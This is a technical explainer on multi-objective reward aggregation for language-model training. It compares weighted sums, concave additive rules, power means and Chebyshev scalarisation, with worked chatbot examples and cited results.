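# Can adding up training objectives express a preference for balance among them?

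## What adding up objectives means, and what a preference for balance is

Multi-objective training means training one AI system to do several things well at once. Developers may want a chatbot to be correct, brief and harmless, but these aims often conflict. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as the default situation for general-purpose language models. The usual training methods maximize a single number, so developers must combine the several scores into one, and most simply add them. Critics object that adding cannot express a very common preference for doing fairly well on everything over excelling at one thing and failing at another. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what they mean by adding.

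An objective is one thing the system should do well, measured by a score where higher is better. Suppose someone who has just lost their job writes to a support chatbot, and the developers score each possible reply from 0 to 10 on two objectives, practical help and warmth.

| Reply | Practical help | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| A precise plan for the coming month, coldly put | 10 | 0 |
| Warm sympathy with no advice in it | 0 | 10 |
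| Some useful advice, fairly kindly put | 5 | 5 |
| Slightly weaker advice, slightly less kindly put | 4 | 4 |

A reply's score vector is the list of scores it gets, such as (10,0) for the cold plan or (0,10) for the empty sympathy. The chatbot's policy is the set of probabilities of all the replies it might give to each message it might receive. A policy also has a score vector, which is the average over its replies. For example, a chatbot that sends the cold plan half the time and the empty sympathy the other half averages (5,5), though it never gives a balanced reply. An aggregation rule is a function that turns a score vector into one number, which developers call the reward when they train on it.

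The reply that scores (4,4) is worse than (5,5) on both objectives, so it is not Pareto-optimal. A reply or policy is Pareto-optimal when no available alternative is better on one objective and at least as good on all the others. The (4,4) reply is still useful for finding out how much someone cares about balance. Its total is 8, against 10 for each of the extremes, but a person who wants balance enough may still rank it above both, reasoning that a little help and a little warmth do more for someone out of work than a cold plan or kind words alone.

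### From several scores to one reward

The usual way to combine objectives is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results, giving w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ for two objectives. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls this linear scalarisation and attributes its popularity to its simplicity. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 is a well-known example. Its reward was a score for accuracy plus a weight times a score for following the required format, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Another model, Kimi k1.5, had a weighted score for length added to its main reward.

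The sizes of the rewards can act as weights even when no weights are written down. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a study of self-correction in Korean, gave +2 for a correct answer and −2 for a wrong one, but only +1 for following the format and −1 for ignoring it. If the two rewards are added, correctness counts twice as much as format, so a correct answer in the wrong format scores 1 and a wrong answer in the right format scores −1.

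The training method determines how this number is used. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each response's reward with the group's average. Training then makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. Because GRPO uses the group's average, it doesn't need a second network to estimate how good a response to expect. With several objectives, according to *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026), the standard approach is to combine each response's scores before comparing the responses. The comparison therefore uses only the combined scores, not the separate ones.

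With equal weights, the four replies get rewards of 10, 10, 10 and 8, which average 9.5. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which is 1 here, so the first three replies each get a training signal of +0.5 and the (4,4) reply gets −1.5. Training therefore encourages the cold plan and the empty sympathy as much as the balanced reply. If only the aggregation rule changes, so that the reward is the lower of the two scores, the rewards become 0, 0, 5 and 4, with an average of 2.25. Training then discourages both extremes and encourages the (4,4) reply.

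### Two meanings of "additive"

In machine learning, an additive reward usually means a weighted sum. Economists and philosophers use "additive" more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* calls a measure of social welfare additively separable when it is a sum of terms that each depend on only one individual's well-being. Similarly, an additive rule for objectives transforms each score separately, using any function the designer chooses, and adds the results, f₁(s₁) + f₂(s₂). A weighted sum is the special case in which each function multiplies its score by a fixed weight.

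The difference changes the ranking in the running example. Taking the square root of each score before adding makes the first few points on an objective worth more than the last few. The extremes then get about 3.16 each, (5,5) gets about 4.47 and (4,4) gets 4, so this additive rule ranks both (5,5) and (4,4) above the extremes. No weighted sum can rank even (5,5) strictly above both extremes.

A good part of the disagreement over whether sums can express balance comes from running these two meanings together. Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *MINT*, trace the lopsided behaviour of trained chatbots to the fact that "an additive reward has no notion of balance". The rule they have in mind is a weighted sum, and of weighted sums the remark is fair. Of additive rules in general it is false, and their own mathematics supplies the counterexample. They describe a family of rules, the power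 means, which for two scores a and b is

M = ((aᵖ + bᵖ) / 2)^(1/p).

At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lower of the two scores, which is the rule Tu and colleagues recommend. For scores above zero, the formula is additive in the wide sense at every finite p, although Tu and colleagues present the family as running from additive to worst-case. At p = ½, for example, it ranks replies exactly as the sum of square roots does, because halving a total and then squaring it never changes which total is larger. A similar sum gives the ranking at every other finite p, using logarithms at p = 0.

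Even the narrow meaning depends on what one calls the score. *CorrGRPO* (2026) writes the total reward as a plain sum of components and notes that any fixed weights are absorbed into them. A developer could likewise absorb a square root by using the square root of each score as a component. The reward would then be a plain sum of the components but not a weighted sum of the original scores from 0 to 10. So a claim about what weighted sums cannot do is meaningful only once the scale of each score is fixed.

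Some rules are not additive in either sense. *LANG* (2026), on reasoning in several languages, gives a reward of 1 when a response keeps to the language of the question, follows the format and has the right answer, and 0 otherwise. No additive rule reproduces that ranking, because the value of each score depends on the others. Getting only the language right earns no more than getting everything wrong, so an additive rule's language term would have to be the same whether the language was right or wrong. The same goes for the format and answer terms, so the total could not be higher when all three are right.

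### What counts as preferring balance

In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025), the AI safety researcher Roland Pihlakas credits economists with the observation that "humans prefer averages in all objectives to extremes in a few", where "averages" means middling results.

Economists define a preference for balance more exactly. A person has one if, when they rank two score vectors equally, they rank any mixture of the two at least as high, and in some cases higher. The vectors are mixed objective by objective, in any proportion. For example, the half-and-half mixture of (10,0) and (0,10) is (5,5), meaning one reply with those scores, not a coin toss between two replies. A weighted sum that ranks two vectors equally also ranks every mixture of them equally, so it meets the "at least as high" condition but not the "in some cases higher" condition.

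A developer can prefer balance in this sense and still value one objective more than another. For example, a developer who thinks help matters twice as much as warmth might rank (5,0) and (0,10) equally, and can still prefer the point halfway between them, (2.5,5), to either.

The Pigou-Dalton principle, from the study of inequality, is an older way of expressing a preference for balance. *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice* (Adler, 2013) traces it to the economists Arthur Pigou in 1912 and Hugh Dalton in 1920. Under the principle, if one person has more of some good than another, it is better to move an amount from the first to the second, provided that nothing is lost in the move, the receiver does not end up with more than the giver, and nobody else's share changes. Applied to objectives, this is an equalising transfer. If a is greater than b, and a −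 d is still at least b + d for some positive amount d, then (a − d, b + d) is an improvement on (a, b). For example, moving three points turns (10,0) into (7,3), and moving five turns it into (5,5).

Applying the principle to objectives instead of people assumes that a point of help and a point of warmth are the same size. If the developers had scored warmth from 0 to 100, the reply at (5,5) would be at (5,50), and its scores would no longer look equal. The definition by mixtures still works after that change, because halfway between two replies is still halfway when one of the scales is stretched. It is therefore the safer definition for scores that different people designed on different scales.

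Neither definition settles whether (4,4) beats (10,0). Going from the cold plan to the weaker balanced reply takes six points off help and adds only four to warmth, so the total falls by two. To measure how large a fall someone would accept, economists use a method that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Serge-Christophe Kolm and says Anthony Atkinson and Amartya Sen popularised. They take an unequal distribution, find the equal one that the person considers just as good, and calculate how much smaller its total is. For the plain sum, the equal counterpart of (10,0) is (5,5), and nothing is lost. For the sum of square roots it is (2.5,2.5), a loss of half the total. For the lower-score rule it is (0,0), a loss of the whole total. Anyone who ranks (4,4) above (10,0) is in effect willing to give up more than a fifth of the total for evenness. People who all say they want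 balance can differ greatly in how much of the total they would give up.

Adler also points out that neither approval of such transfers nor separability, the feature that lets a total be built person by person, implies the other. The same is true of objectives. The sum of square roots is additive and favours equalising transfers. The lower-score rule favours them in the two-objective case but is not additive. The sum of squares is additive but works against balance, giving 100 to each extreme and only 50 to (5,5). So knowing that a rule is additive is not enough to tell how it treats a lopsided reply.

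### Balance and moderation

Pihlakas distinguishes balance across objectives from moderation, which concerns a single objective. Living things keep their temperature, food intake and so on within a healthy range, a process biologists call homeostasis. Going past that range harms the objective itself, so overeating is bad for nutrition even if it takes nothing away from other objectives.

A chatbot's reply can be too short or too long, so a developer will give the highest score to replies near some target length. A higher score is then always better, because the score already accounts for moderation before it is combined with any others. Balance matters at the next step, when the developer decides how much a good score for length is worth if the score for warmth is poor. Someone can want either moderation or balance without the other. For example, a person saving for emergencies may see no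 point at which more savings become harmful, and still want to stop neglecting everything else to save.

Pihlakas's best-known illustration is that eating twice the normal amount does not make up for having nothing to drink. Eating that much is bad in itself (moderation), and even if it were harmless, it would not relieve thirst (balance). The example contains both ideas, which may be one reason people confuse them.

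*Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* attributes the tendency of systems to push one convenient objective to extremes to "simple summation or linear weighting". One simple formula it proposes instead is to square each objective's distance from its target, weight the squares and add them up as a penalty. This penalty is still a sum of separately transformed scores, so it is additive in the wide sense, though not in the narrow sense criticized in the essay.

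### Ranking, reach and training

Someone who says that sums cannot produce balance may be making any of three claims, and different evidence bears on each.

The claim may be about whether a rule can rank (5,5), or (4,4), above the extremes. We can check this with arithmetic, without an experiment.

The question may instead be about which policies the rule can lead to, supposing that training finds the policy with the highest reward. The answer then depends on the available choices as well as the rule. If the chatbot could also write a reply worth (6,6), the plain sum would select it, because it totals 12 and the best alternative totals 10, although the plain sum expresses no preference for balance. If the only choices were (10,0), (0,10) and (4,4), the plain sum would never select (4,4), which totals only 8. Chen and colleagues state more generally that weighted sums miss some Pareto-optimal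 trade-offs when the available ones curve inward, as these three do.

The claim may instead be about what a real training run does. Only experiments can test that, since training often stops well short of the best available policy. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *GDPO* that when one objective is much easier than the rest, the model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights. This problem arises from how the model learns, so a developer could run into it even if the rule's ranking is exactly right.

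*MINT* moves from one of these claims to the other within two sentences. Tu and colleagues first say that, during training, optimisation collapses onto whichever objective is easiest to improve, then say the root cause is a defect in what the reward can rank. Weighted sums do have that defect. But a model might drift towards warmth simply because warmth is easier to learn than useful advice, and in that case a better ranking would not be enough to stop it.

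## What a weighted sum can rank and which policies it can reach

A weighted sum cannot express a preference for balance. Preferring balance means ranking some mixtures of two equally ranked score vectors above both, but a weighted sum gives every such mixture the same total as the originals. Suppose the sum gives two score vectors, a and b, the same total T. A mixture with share t of a and share 1 − t of b scores t·aᵢ + (1 − t)·bᵢ on each objective i. Its weighted total is therefore tT + (1 − t)T = T, whatever the weights, the proportions or the number of objectives.

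Changing the weights changes which vectors tie, but any mixture of tied vectors still has the same score as they do. If help gets double weight, for instance, (5,0), (0,10) and the point halfway between them all have a score of 10.

### Why no weights put (4,4) first

Some people would go further and rank the weaker balanced reply, (4,4), above both the cold plan at (10,0) and the empty sympathy at (0,10). For a weighted sum to agree with them, its weights w₁ and w₂ would have to satisfy two inequalities:

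4w₁ + 4w₂ > 10w₁

4w₁ + 4w₂ > 10w₂

Adding the inequalities gives 8(w₁ + w₂) > 10(w₁ + w₂), which holds only if the weights sum to less than zero. Two negative weights would satisfy this, but they would also rank a useless reply at (0,0) above every other reply.

If the weights add up to 1, the (4,4) reply always scores 4. With weights of 0.5 each, both extremes score 5. Raising the weight on help to 0.6 lowers the empty sympathy to 4, level with the balanced reply, but raises the cold plan to 6. Changing the weights raises one extreme's score by as much as it lowers the other's, so the better of the two never scores less than 5. A (5,5) reply always scores exactly 5, so no weights put it strictly above both extremes.

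### Points that no weights select

Geometry partly determines which policies a weighted sum can lead to. We can plot each available reply as a dot on a graph, with practical help along the bottom and warmth up the side. All the points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line that slopes down to the right. Equal weights give a slope of 45 degrees, and more weight on help makes the line steeper. The reply with the highest weighted total is the last dot the line touches as it moves up and to the right without changing its slope.

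Now suppose the chatbot has five replies to choose from, at (10,0), (7,2), (4,4), (2,7) and (0,10). All five are Pareto-optimal, because switching from any of them to another lowers the score on one objective. Joined up, the dots form a curve that sags towards the bottom left corner of the graph. Whatever its slope, the sliding line passes the three middle dots before it has passed both end dots, so no weights select the middle replies.

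The set of Pareto-optimal score vectors is called the Pareto front. Chen and colleagues note that when the front bends inwards, as this one does, a weighted sum finds only the endpoints. If the front bulged outwards instead, with replies at (10,0), (9,5), (7.5,7.5), (5,9) and (0,10), each reply would have the highest weighted sum for some choice of weights.

Many fronts bend outwards in some places and inwards in others, and the harm depends on how deep the inward bend is. With replies at (8,5), (6,6) and (5,8), no weights select the middle one, since it totals 12 and its neighbours each total 13. But a developer who wanted (6,6) could take either neighbour and lose little. They would lose much more if the nearest replies the weights could select were (10,0) and (0,10).

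*Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, 2013) tested a weighted sum on such a front in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward. A simulated submarine was trained on a game called Deep Sea Treasure, where the richer treasures lie farther away, so it has to trade treasure against time. The front in this game bends inwards along its whole length. The paper compared methods by hypervolume, the area of all the outcomes that at least one of a method's policies matches or beats, measured from a fixed bad outcome (here 25 steps and no treasure). A weighted sum scored 762, and a rule based on the largest shortfall scored 938.

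In the standard version of the game, the nearest treasure is worth 1 and takes one step to reach, while the farthest is worth 124 and takes 19 steps. The policies that reach these two treasures cover an area of 24 × 1 + 6 × 123 = 762. This matches the weighted sum's result, as we would expect if the method finds only the two ends of the front.

### What randomising changes

The case against weighted sums looks weaker once policies may randomise, because a policy's score on each objective is an average over its replies. If only (10,0), (0,10) and (4,4) are available, mixing them can produce any average in the triangle they form. The triangle's outer edge is the straight line from (10,0) to (0,10), and (4,4) lies below it. A chatbot that chooses between the cold plan and the empty sympathy by coin toss averages (5,5), which beats (4,4) on both objectives.

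So (4,4) is Pareto-optimal among single replies but not among policies. A developer who cares only about averages loses nothing when the weighted sum passes over it. (Whether an average of (5,5) is any comfort to a user who receives just one of the two replies is a separate question.)

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the set of average score vectors that policies can achieve is also convex for systems that make a long series of decisions. This means that if two points are in the set, so is every point on the straight line between them. Their result covers problems with finitely many situations and actions, in which later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

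This is obvious if a system may toss a coin once at the start and then follow one of two policies throughout. Lu and colleagues showed that the coin toss is unnecessary, because a single policy can achieve every point on the line by randomising afresh in each situation, with probabilities that stay the same over time. Researchers had believed for more than a decade that such policies produce irregularly shaped sets, which was the main reason for thinking weighted sums too weak.

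Convexity matters because a convex set has no dents, so a straight line can touch it at any point on its edge with the rest of the set on one side. The slope of that line gives the weights. Lu and colleagues conclude that every Pareto-optimal average maximises some weighted sum.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made the result more exact for tasks with a fixed number of steps. It showed that the set of achievable averages is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and a finite number of corners. The Pareto-optimal policies are exactly those that maximise some weighted sum in which every weight is above zero. Neither result holds for deterministic policies, which always make the same choice in the same situation.

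This is a good defence of the weighted sum, but the theorems are about all possible policies, and a particular neural network can represent only some of them. Also, if a company sets its chatbot to always give the most likely reply, the chatbot no longer randomises and the dents come back.

### Flat stretches of the front

A policy can also maximise a weighted sum without being the only one that does. Under equal weights, every policy on the line between (10,0) and (0,10) has the same total. The coin-tossing chatbot therefore maximises the sum, but so does one that always sends the cold plan, and the reward gives training no basis for preferring either. If the weight on help is even slightly above one half, always sending the cold plan is the only maximiser, and if it is slightly below, always sending the empty sympathy is.

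Adjusting the weights is therefore a poor way to control the trade-off between objectives. Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a small problem in which a system faces one of two situations at each step. In the first, it chooses between rewards of (1,5) and (5,1), and in the second, between (10,1) and (5,2). The two situations are equally likely to come next, and each step's rewards count half as much as those of the step before.

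Starting from the first situation, the front has corners at (4,8.5), (6.5,8) and (12.5,2), joined by straight edges. If the two weights add up to 1, a weight on the first objective below one sixth selects the first corner, a weight between one sixth and one half selects the second, and a higher weight selects the third. A policy partway along an edge maximises the weighted sum only when that weight is exactly one sixth (for the first edge) or one half (for the second), where it ties with everything else on that edge.

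Lu and colleagues argue that in practice nobody can find such weights or hold them steady, because the smallest error sends the system to a corner. Even with the right weights, the algorithm would return an arbitrary point on the edge. Most reinforcement learning algorithms also favour deterministic policies, which makes the corners even more likely. So the theorem that every Pareto-optimal average maximises some weighted sum does little to help a developer reach a particular average.

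The proposed remedy is to add a regulariser, a bonus in the reward that depends on the policy's probabilities and not on the scores. It should be strongly concave, so that a mixture of two different policies gets a larger bonus than the two get on average. One example is entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. With the regulariser, two different policies can no longer tie for first place, because a mixture of them would have the same weighted total and a larger bonus.

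With the bonus in place, each set of weights has one best outcome, and a small change in the weights shifts it only a little. A larger bonus makes training steadier but moves the result further from a solution to the original problem. Lu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots, where it did better than earlier weighted-sum methods and varied less between training runs. On one robot, a one-legged hopper, the largest bonus they tried lowered final performance.

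The bonus encourages a chatbot to spread its probability over different replies, even if all of them are lopsided. The coin-tossing chatbot at (5,5) benefits from tossing coins, not from having a balanced average.

### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers of language models often use a different regulariser, which penalises moving away from the starting model. They usually measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over replies the new policy gives, of the logarithm of the ratio of each reply's new probability to its old one. It is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise.

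Write π₀(y) for the starting probability of reply y, π(y) for the new one, R(y) for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise

Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution line by line. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation attaches a multiplier λ to that condition. Differentiating with respect to π(y) and setting the result to zero gives

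R(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each reply's starting probability is multiplied by an exponential of its reward, and then all the probabilities are rescaled.

No other policy does as well as the one in the formula. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves this by rewriting the quantity to maximise as β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and that policy. β log Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is smallest only when the two policies are the same. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses the same rewriting to show that any other policy falls short of the maximum by an amount proportional to its divergence from the best one.

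According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists derived versions of it in the 2000s, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. The entropy bonus is the special case where the starting policy gives every choice the same probability.

If the reward is a weighted sum, the exponential splits into one factor for each objective:

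exp(R/β) = exp(w₁s₁/β) · exp(w₂s₂/β).

With both weights equal to 1, the balanced reply at (5,5) gets a factor of exp(5/β) for each objective, while the cold plan at (10,0) gets a factor of exp(10/β) for its plan and 1 for warmth. Both products are exp(10/β), so the two replies get the same boost. Suppose β is 5 and the starting model sends each extreme reply 40% of the time and each balanced reply 10% of the time.

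| Reply | Before training | Multiplier | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10,0) | 40% | 7.39 | 41.4% |
| (0,10) | 40% | 7.39 | 41.4% |
| (5,5) | 10% | 7.39 | 10.3% |
| (4,4) | 10% | 4.95 | 6.9% |

The cold plan was four times as likely as the (5,5) reply before training, and it still is afterwards. Weakening the penalty would push the probability of the (4,4) reply toward zero but leave that ratio unchanged. So the penalty settles the tie by preserving the starting model's relative probabilities. If the starting model mostly gave balanced replies, the trained one would too, but the weighted sum would not be the reason.

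The penalty also lets the developer shift the policy more gradually by changing the weights. Suppose the cold plan and the empty sympathy start out equally likely, and the developer moves the weights to 1.1 for help and 0.9 for warmth, so that the cold plan totals 11 and the sympathy 9. With β at 5, the cold plan becomes about 1.5 times as likely as the sympathy. With β at 0.1, it becomes almost 500 million times as likely, so the policy again practically jumps from corner to corner.

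These figures describe the best policy under the penalty, and a real training run may stop well short of it. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, uses the same formula to describe training on human feedback. Gans also points out that when a model must serve several objectives, or uncertain ones, tilting it towards a single fixed weighting makes it less adaptable to the others.

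### Chebyshev scalarisation

A developer who wants to reach the dents, or to choose a point on a flat edge, can replace the weighted sum. The best-known alternative is Chebyshev (or Tchebycheff) scalarisation. It starts from an ideal point made up of the best achievable score on each objective, here (10,10), which no available reply attains. It then multiplies each objective's shortfall from the ideal by a weight and picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest.

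With weights of one half, the cold plan has weighted shortfalls of 0 and 5, and its result is the larger, 5. The empty sympathy also gets 5, while the (5,5) reply gets 2.5 and the (4,4) reply gets 3. Smaller results are better, so the rule ranks both balanced replies above both extremes, which no weighted sum can do. When the two objectives have equal weights and the same ideal score, the rule ranks replies by the lower of their two scores.

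On the graph, the points that tie under this rule form a right angle instead of a straight line, and the corner can reach into a dent. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1983 theorem that an option minimises the largest weighted shortfall for some choice of weights exactly when it is weakly Pareto-optimal. An option is weakly Pareto-optimal when no alternative is better on every objective.

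The rule guarantees only weak Pareto optimality. Replies at (5,5) and (5,8) both have a largest shortfall of 2.5, so the rule ties them, although the second is warmer and just as helpful. If one option's largest shortfall is smaller than every other option's, that option is Pareto-optimal, but when several tie for the smallest, the rule may return one that a developer could improve on one objective without making it worse on another.

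The rule also gives better control on flat edges. Suppose a policy mixes the cold plan and the empty sympathy, and the weights are two thirds on help and one third on warmth. The larger weighted shortfall is smallest when the two weighted shortfalls are equal, at an average of about (6.7, 3.3), which means sending the plan two thirds of the time. Maximising a weighted sum with the same weights would mean sending it every time. Qiu and colleagues recommend Chebyshev scalarisation largely for this reason. They apply it to a policy's averages, so for them a chatbot that tosses a fair coin between extremes still counts as balanced.

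### The smooth version

Using the largest shortfall makes training difficult. Training adjusts a model along the gradient, the direction in which the result improves fastest, and here the gradient depends only on the worst objective. When a different objective becomes the worst, the direction changes abruptly, and the model can swing back and forth between objectives. For well-behaved (convex) problems, Lin and colleagues put the number of steps needed to reach an error of ε at around 1/ε², compared with 1/ε for a smooth rule. For an error of 0.01, that is on the order of 10,000 steps instead of 100.

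They therefore proposed a smooth version, which replaces the largest weighted shortfall with

μ · log(exp(d₁/μ) + exp(d₂/μ)),

where d₁ and d₂ are the weighted shortfalls and μ, a positive number, sets the amount of smoothing. For the cold plan with μ = 1, the shortfalls are 0 and 5, and their exponentials are 1 and about 148.4. These add up to 149.4, and the logarithm of that is 5.01, very close to the true maximum of 5. The exponential has made the larger shortfall so dominant that the smaller one barely counts.

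With μ = 10, dividing the shortfalls by 10 gives 0 and 0.5. Their exponentials are 1 and 1.65, so both objectives matter. The logarithm of their sum is 0.974, and multiplying by 10 gives 9.74. Smaller results are better in every column below.

| Reply | Weighted shortfalls | Largest | Smooth, μ = 1 | Smooth, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10,0) | 0 and 5 | 5 | 5.01 | 9.74 |
| (0,10) | 5 and 0 | 5 | 5.01 | 9.74 |
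| (5,5) | 2.5 and 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.19 | 9.43 |
| (4,4) | 3 and 3 | 3 | 3.69 | 9.93 |

With little smoothing (a small μ), the ranking is the same as for the largest shortfall. The (4,4) reply drops below the extremes at a μ of about 6, but the (5,5) reply still comes first at μ = 10. As μ grows further, the rule behaves more like a weighted sum.

Smoothing also spreads the training signal across the objectives. For the cold plan with μ = 1, over 99% of the gradient goes to improving warmth. With μ = 10, about 62% goes to warmth and the rest goes to help.

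Lin and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, every Pareto-optimal point is reachable if μ is small enough. If the front bends outwards everywhere, any μ works. A developer has to choose μ carefully because too much smoothing puts any dents in the front out of reach, and too little makes the gradient unstable again.

As with the power means, the steps after the sum in smooth Chebyshev never change which of two totals is larger, so the ranking depends only on a sum of exponentials, each taken of a single score. Smooth Chebyshev is therefore additive in the wide sense for every μ above zero, although the hard version it approximates is not.

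### What experiments have found

In 2024 tests, Lin and colleagues trained one network on three vision tasks with photographs of indoor scenes, and compared it with a separate network for each task. On average, the hard Chebyshev rule did 5.7% worse than the separate networks, its smooth version did 8.5% better, and an equally weighted sum did 0.9% better.

More recent results with robots are less favorable to both versions. In *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) trained a wheeled robot to search for objects while exploring the area and limiting its own exposure. They used eight sets of weights and five training runs. The hard rule had a hypervolume of 0.122, compared with 0.199 for a weighted sum. The smooth version's hypervolume rose steadily from 0.125 with μ = 0.01 to 0.200 with μ = 10, where it was most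 like a weighted sum.

Their own method, which lowers μ during training but raises it again whenever the gradients of different objectives conflict, reached 0.291. Most of the improvement seems to come from how the method handles conflicting gradients, and rather little from the aggregation rule. In follow-up tests that changed one part of the method at a time, fixing μ at 5 gave 0.290, and even fixing it at 0.01 gave 0.276. Removing a separate step, which strips out the part of each gradient that works against another objective, lowered the result to 0.187.

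Murillo-González and colleagues also describe weighted sums as theoretically unable to reach the inward-bending parts of a front. That is right for single outcomes and deterministic policies. Lu and colleagues showed that the front has no such parts when policies can randomise and their outcomes are averaged, at least with finitely many situations and actions. Their proof doesn't strictly cover a robot, which moves through a continuous world, but the weighted sum's lower result may well have more to do with training than with the shape of the front.

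*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a set of city-planning problems in which a system divides resources among competing demands. Dents in the front matter here because the researchers test each trained policy deterministically, which prevents it from making up for a dent by randomising. Of the rules they tried for combining objectives, smooth Chebyshev was the most robust on fronts that bend sharply inwards.

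The ideal point isn't known in advance, so Jiang and colleagues used the best score seen so far on each objective. They acknowledge that training can become less stable because this point moves whenever the system finds a better score, but they report that the system learns well in the end.

Being able to reach a point in theory did not guarantee reaching it in training. On a simple problem with an outward-bending front, their system with smooth Chebyshev achieved the full ideal hypervolume. On the two hardest problems, it achieved only 28% and 30% of the ideal, the best results among the four methods compared. Results on the problem where it achieved 28% also varied widely from run to run.

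Part of the difficulty was that some objectives in the benchmark give no reward until the system has produced enough of something, for example more than five units. A system that tries to compromise may use up the resources on three or four units and get no reward. Smooth Chebyshev puts most of its weight on the objective that is furthest behind, but this helps little while small improvements on that objective earn no reward.

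## Adding up scores after a transformation that favours balance

An additive rule can express a preference for balance if each of its transformations is concave, meaning that each additional point on an objective adds less to the total than the one before. The square root is concave, so the sum of square roots ranks the weaker balanced reply at (4,4), which scores 4, above the cold plan and the empty sympathy, which each score about 3.16.

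Concavity matters because of what it does to mixtures. If f is concave, its value at a mixture of two scores a and b is at least as high as the same mixture of its values:

f(ta + (1 − t)b) ≥ t·f(a) + (1 − t)·f(b).

If two replies tie with a total of T, applying the inequality to each objective and adding the results shows that the mixture's total is at least tT + (1 − t)T = T. If the transformations are strictly concave, so that their graphs have no straight stretches, a mixture of two different replies that tie always ranks above both.

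### How far the converse holds

The economists Gérard Debreu and Tjalling Koopmans proved in 1982 that an additive rule can favour balance only if all its transformations, except possibly one, are concave. Their theorem assumes that each score ranges over an open interval, that no transformation is constant, and that the rule favours mixtures everywhere, so that a mixture never ranks below both of its ingredients. Lara (2026), in *On Debreu-Koopmans Theorem for Additively Decomposed Quasiconvex Functions with Applications*, states the theorem for functions with the mirror-image property, so "convex" there becomes "concave" for scores where higher is better.

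Suppose the transformations are smooth and rising, and the curves for help and warmth both bend upwards at some point. From that point, we could trade a little help for warmth, or make the opposite trade, at the rate that would leave the total unchanged if the curves were straight. Because both curves bend upwards, either trade slightly raises the total. The starting point is halfway between the two results, so the rule ranks a mixture of the two below either one.

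The total can still favour balance when one transformation bends upwards, if the others bend downwards enough to make up for it. For example, the total could be the logarithm of help plus the exponential of one tenth of warmth. Replies at (1,10) and (5.57,0) then both total about 2.72, and the reply halfway between them, at (3.29,5), totals 2.84. This exception doesn't apply when a developer uses the same transformation for every objective, since if one transformation weren't concave, none would be.

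The theorem also rules out jumps, because every transformation in such a rule must be continuous. If a developer adds a bonus for reaching a pass mark in warmth, for example, the rule will rank some mixture below both of its ingredients.

Lara looks for a weaker property that doesn't require concavity. If each transformation only rises, or rises to a single peak and then falls, moving straight from any option towards the best one never lowers the total. Lara presents this as a way around the theorem's restriction, but a total can have this property without favouring balance. With our two scores, the best conceivable reply is (10,10), and moving straight towards it raises any score below 10. Even the sum of squares, which favours imbalance, therefore has the property.

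### From the average to the lowest score

The square-root rule is one of the power means, a family in which a lower exponent p means a stronger preference for balance. Xiong and Singh (2025) use a weighted version with p no higher than 1 in *Projection Optimization*, and note that it follows from natural axioms in social choice theory. The table includes a reply at (9,1), a good plan with a trace of warmth, because the geometric mean and power means with a lower p all give (10,0) a score of zero.

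| Rule | p | (5,5) | (4,4) | (9,1) | (10,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Square-root rule | ½ | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 5 | 4 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Lower score | −∞ | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

A developer who isn't sure which p to use could start from comparisons like these. Someone who finds (9,1) and (4,4) equally good has preferences that match the square-root rule, and someone who prefers even (2,2) to (9,1) needs a p of about −1 or lower.

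The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product, so ranking replies by either gives the same order. Economists call the product of people's utilities Nash welfare. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, apply it to training on feedback from groups that disagree. In their example, half of a population values three options at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. All three options total 1, so they tie on the plain sum. Their products are 0, ¼ and 0, so the second option, the compromise, has the highest Nash welfare.

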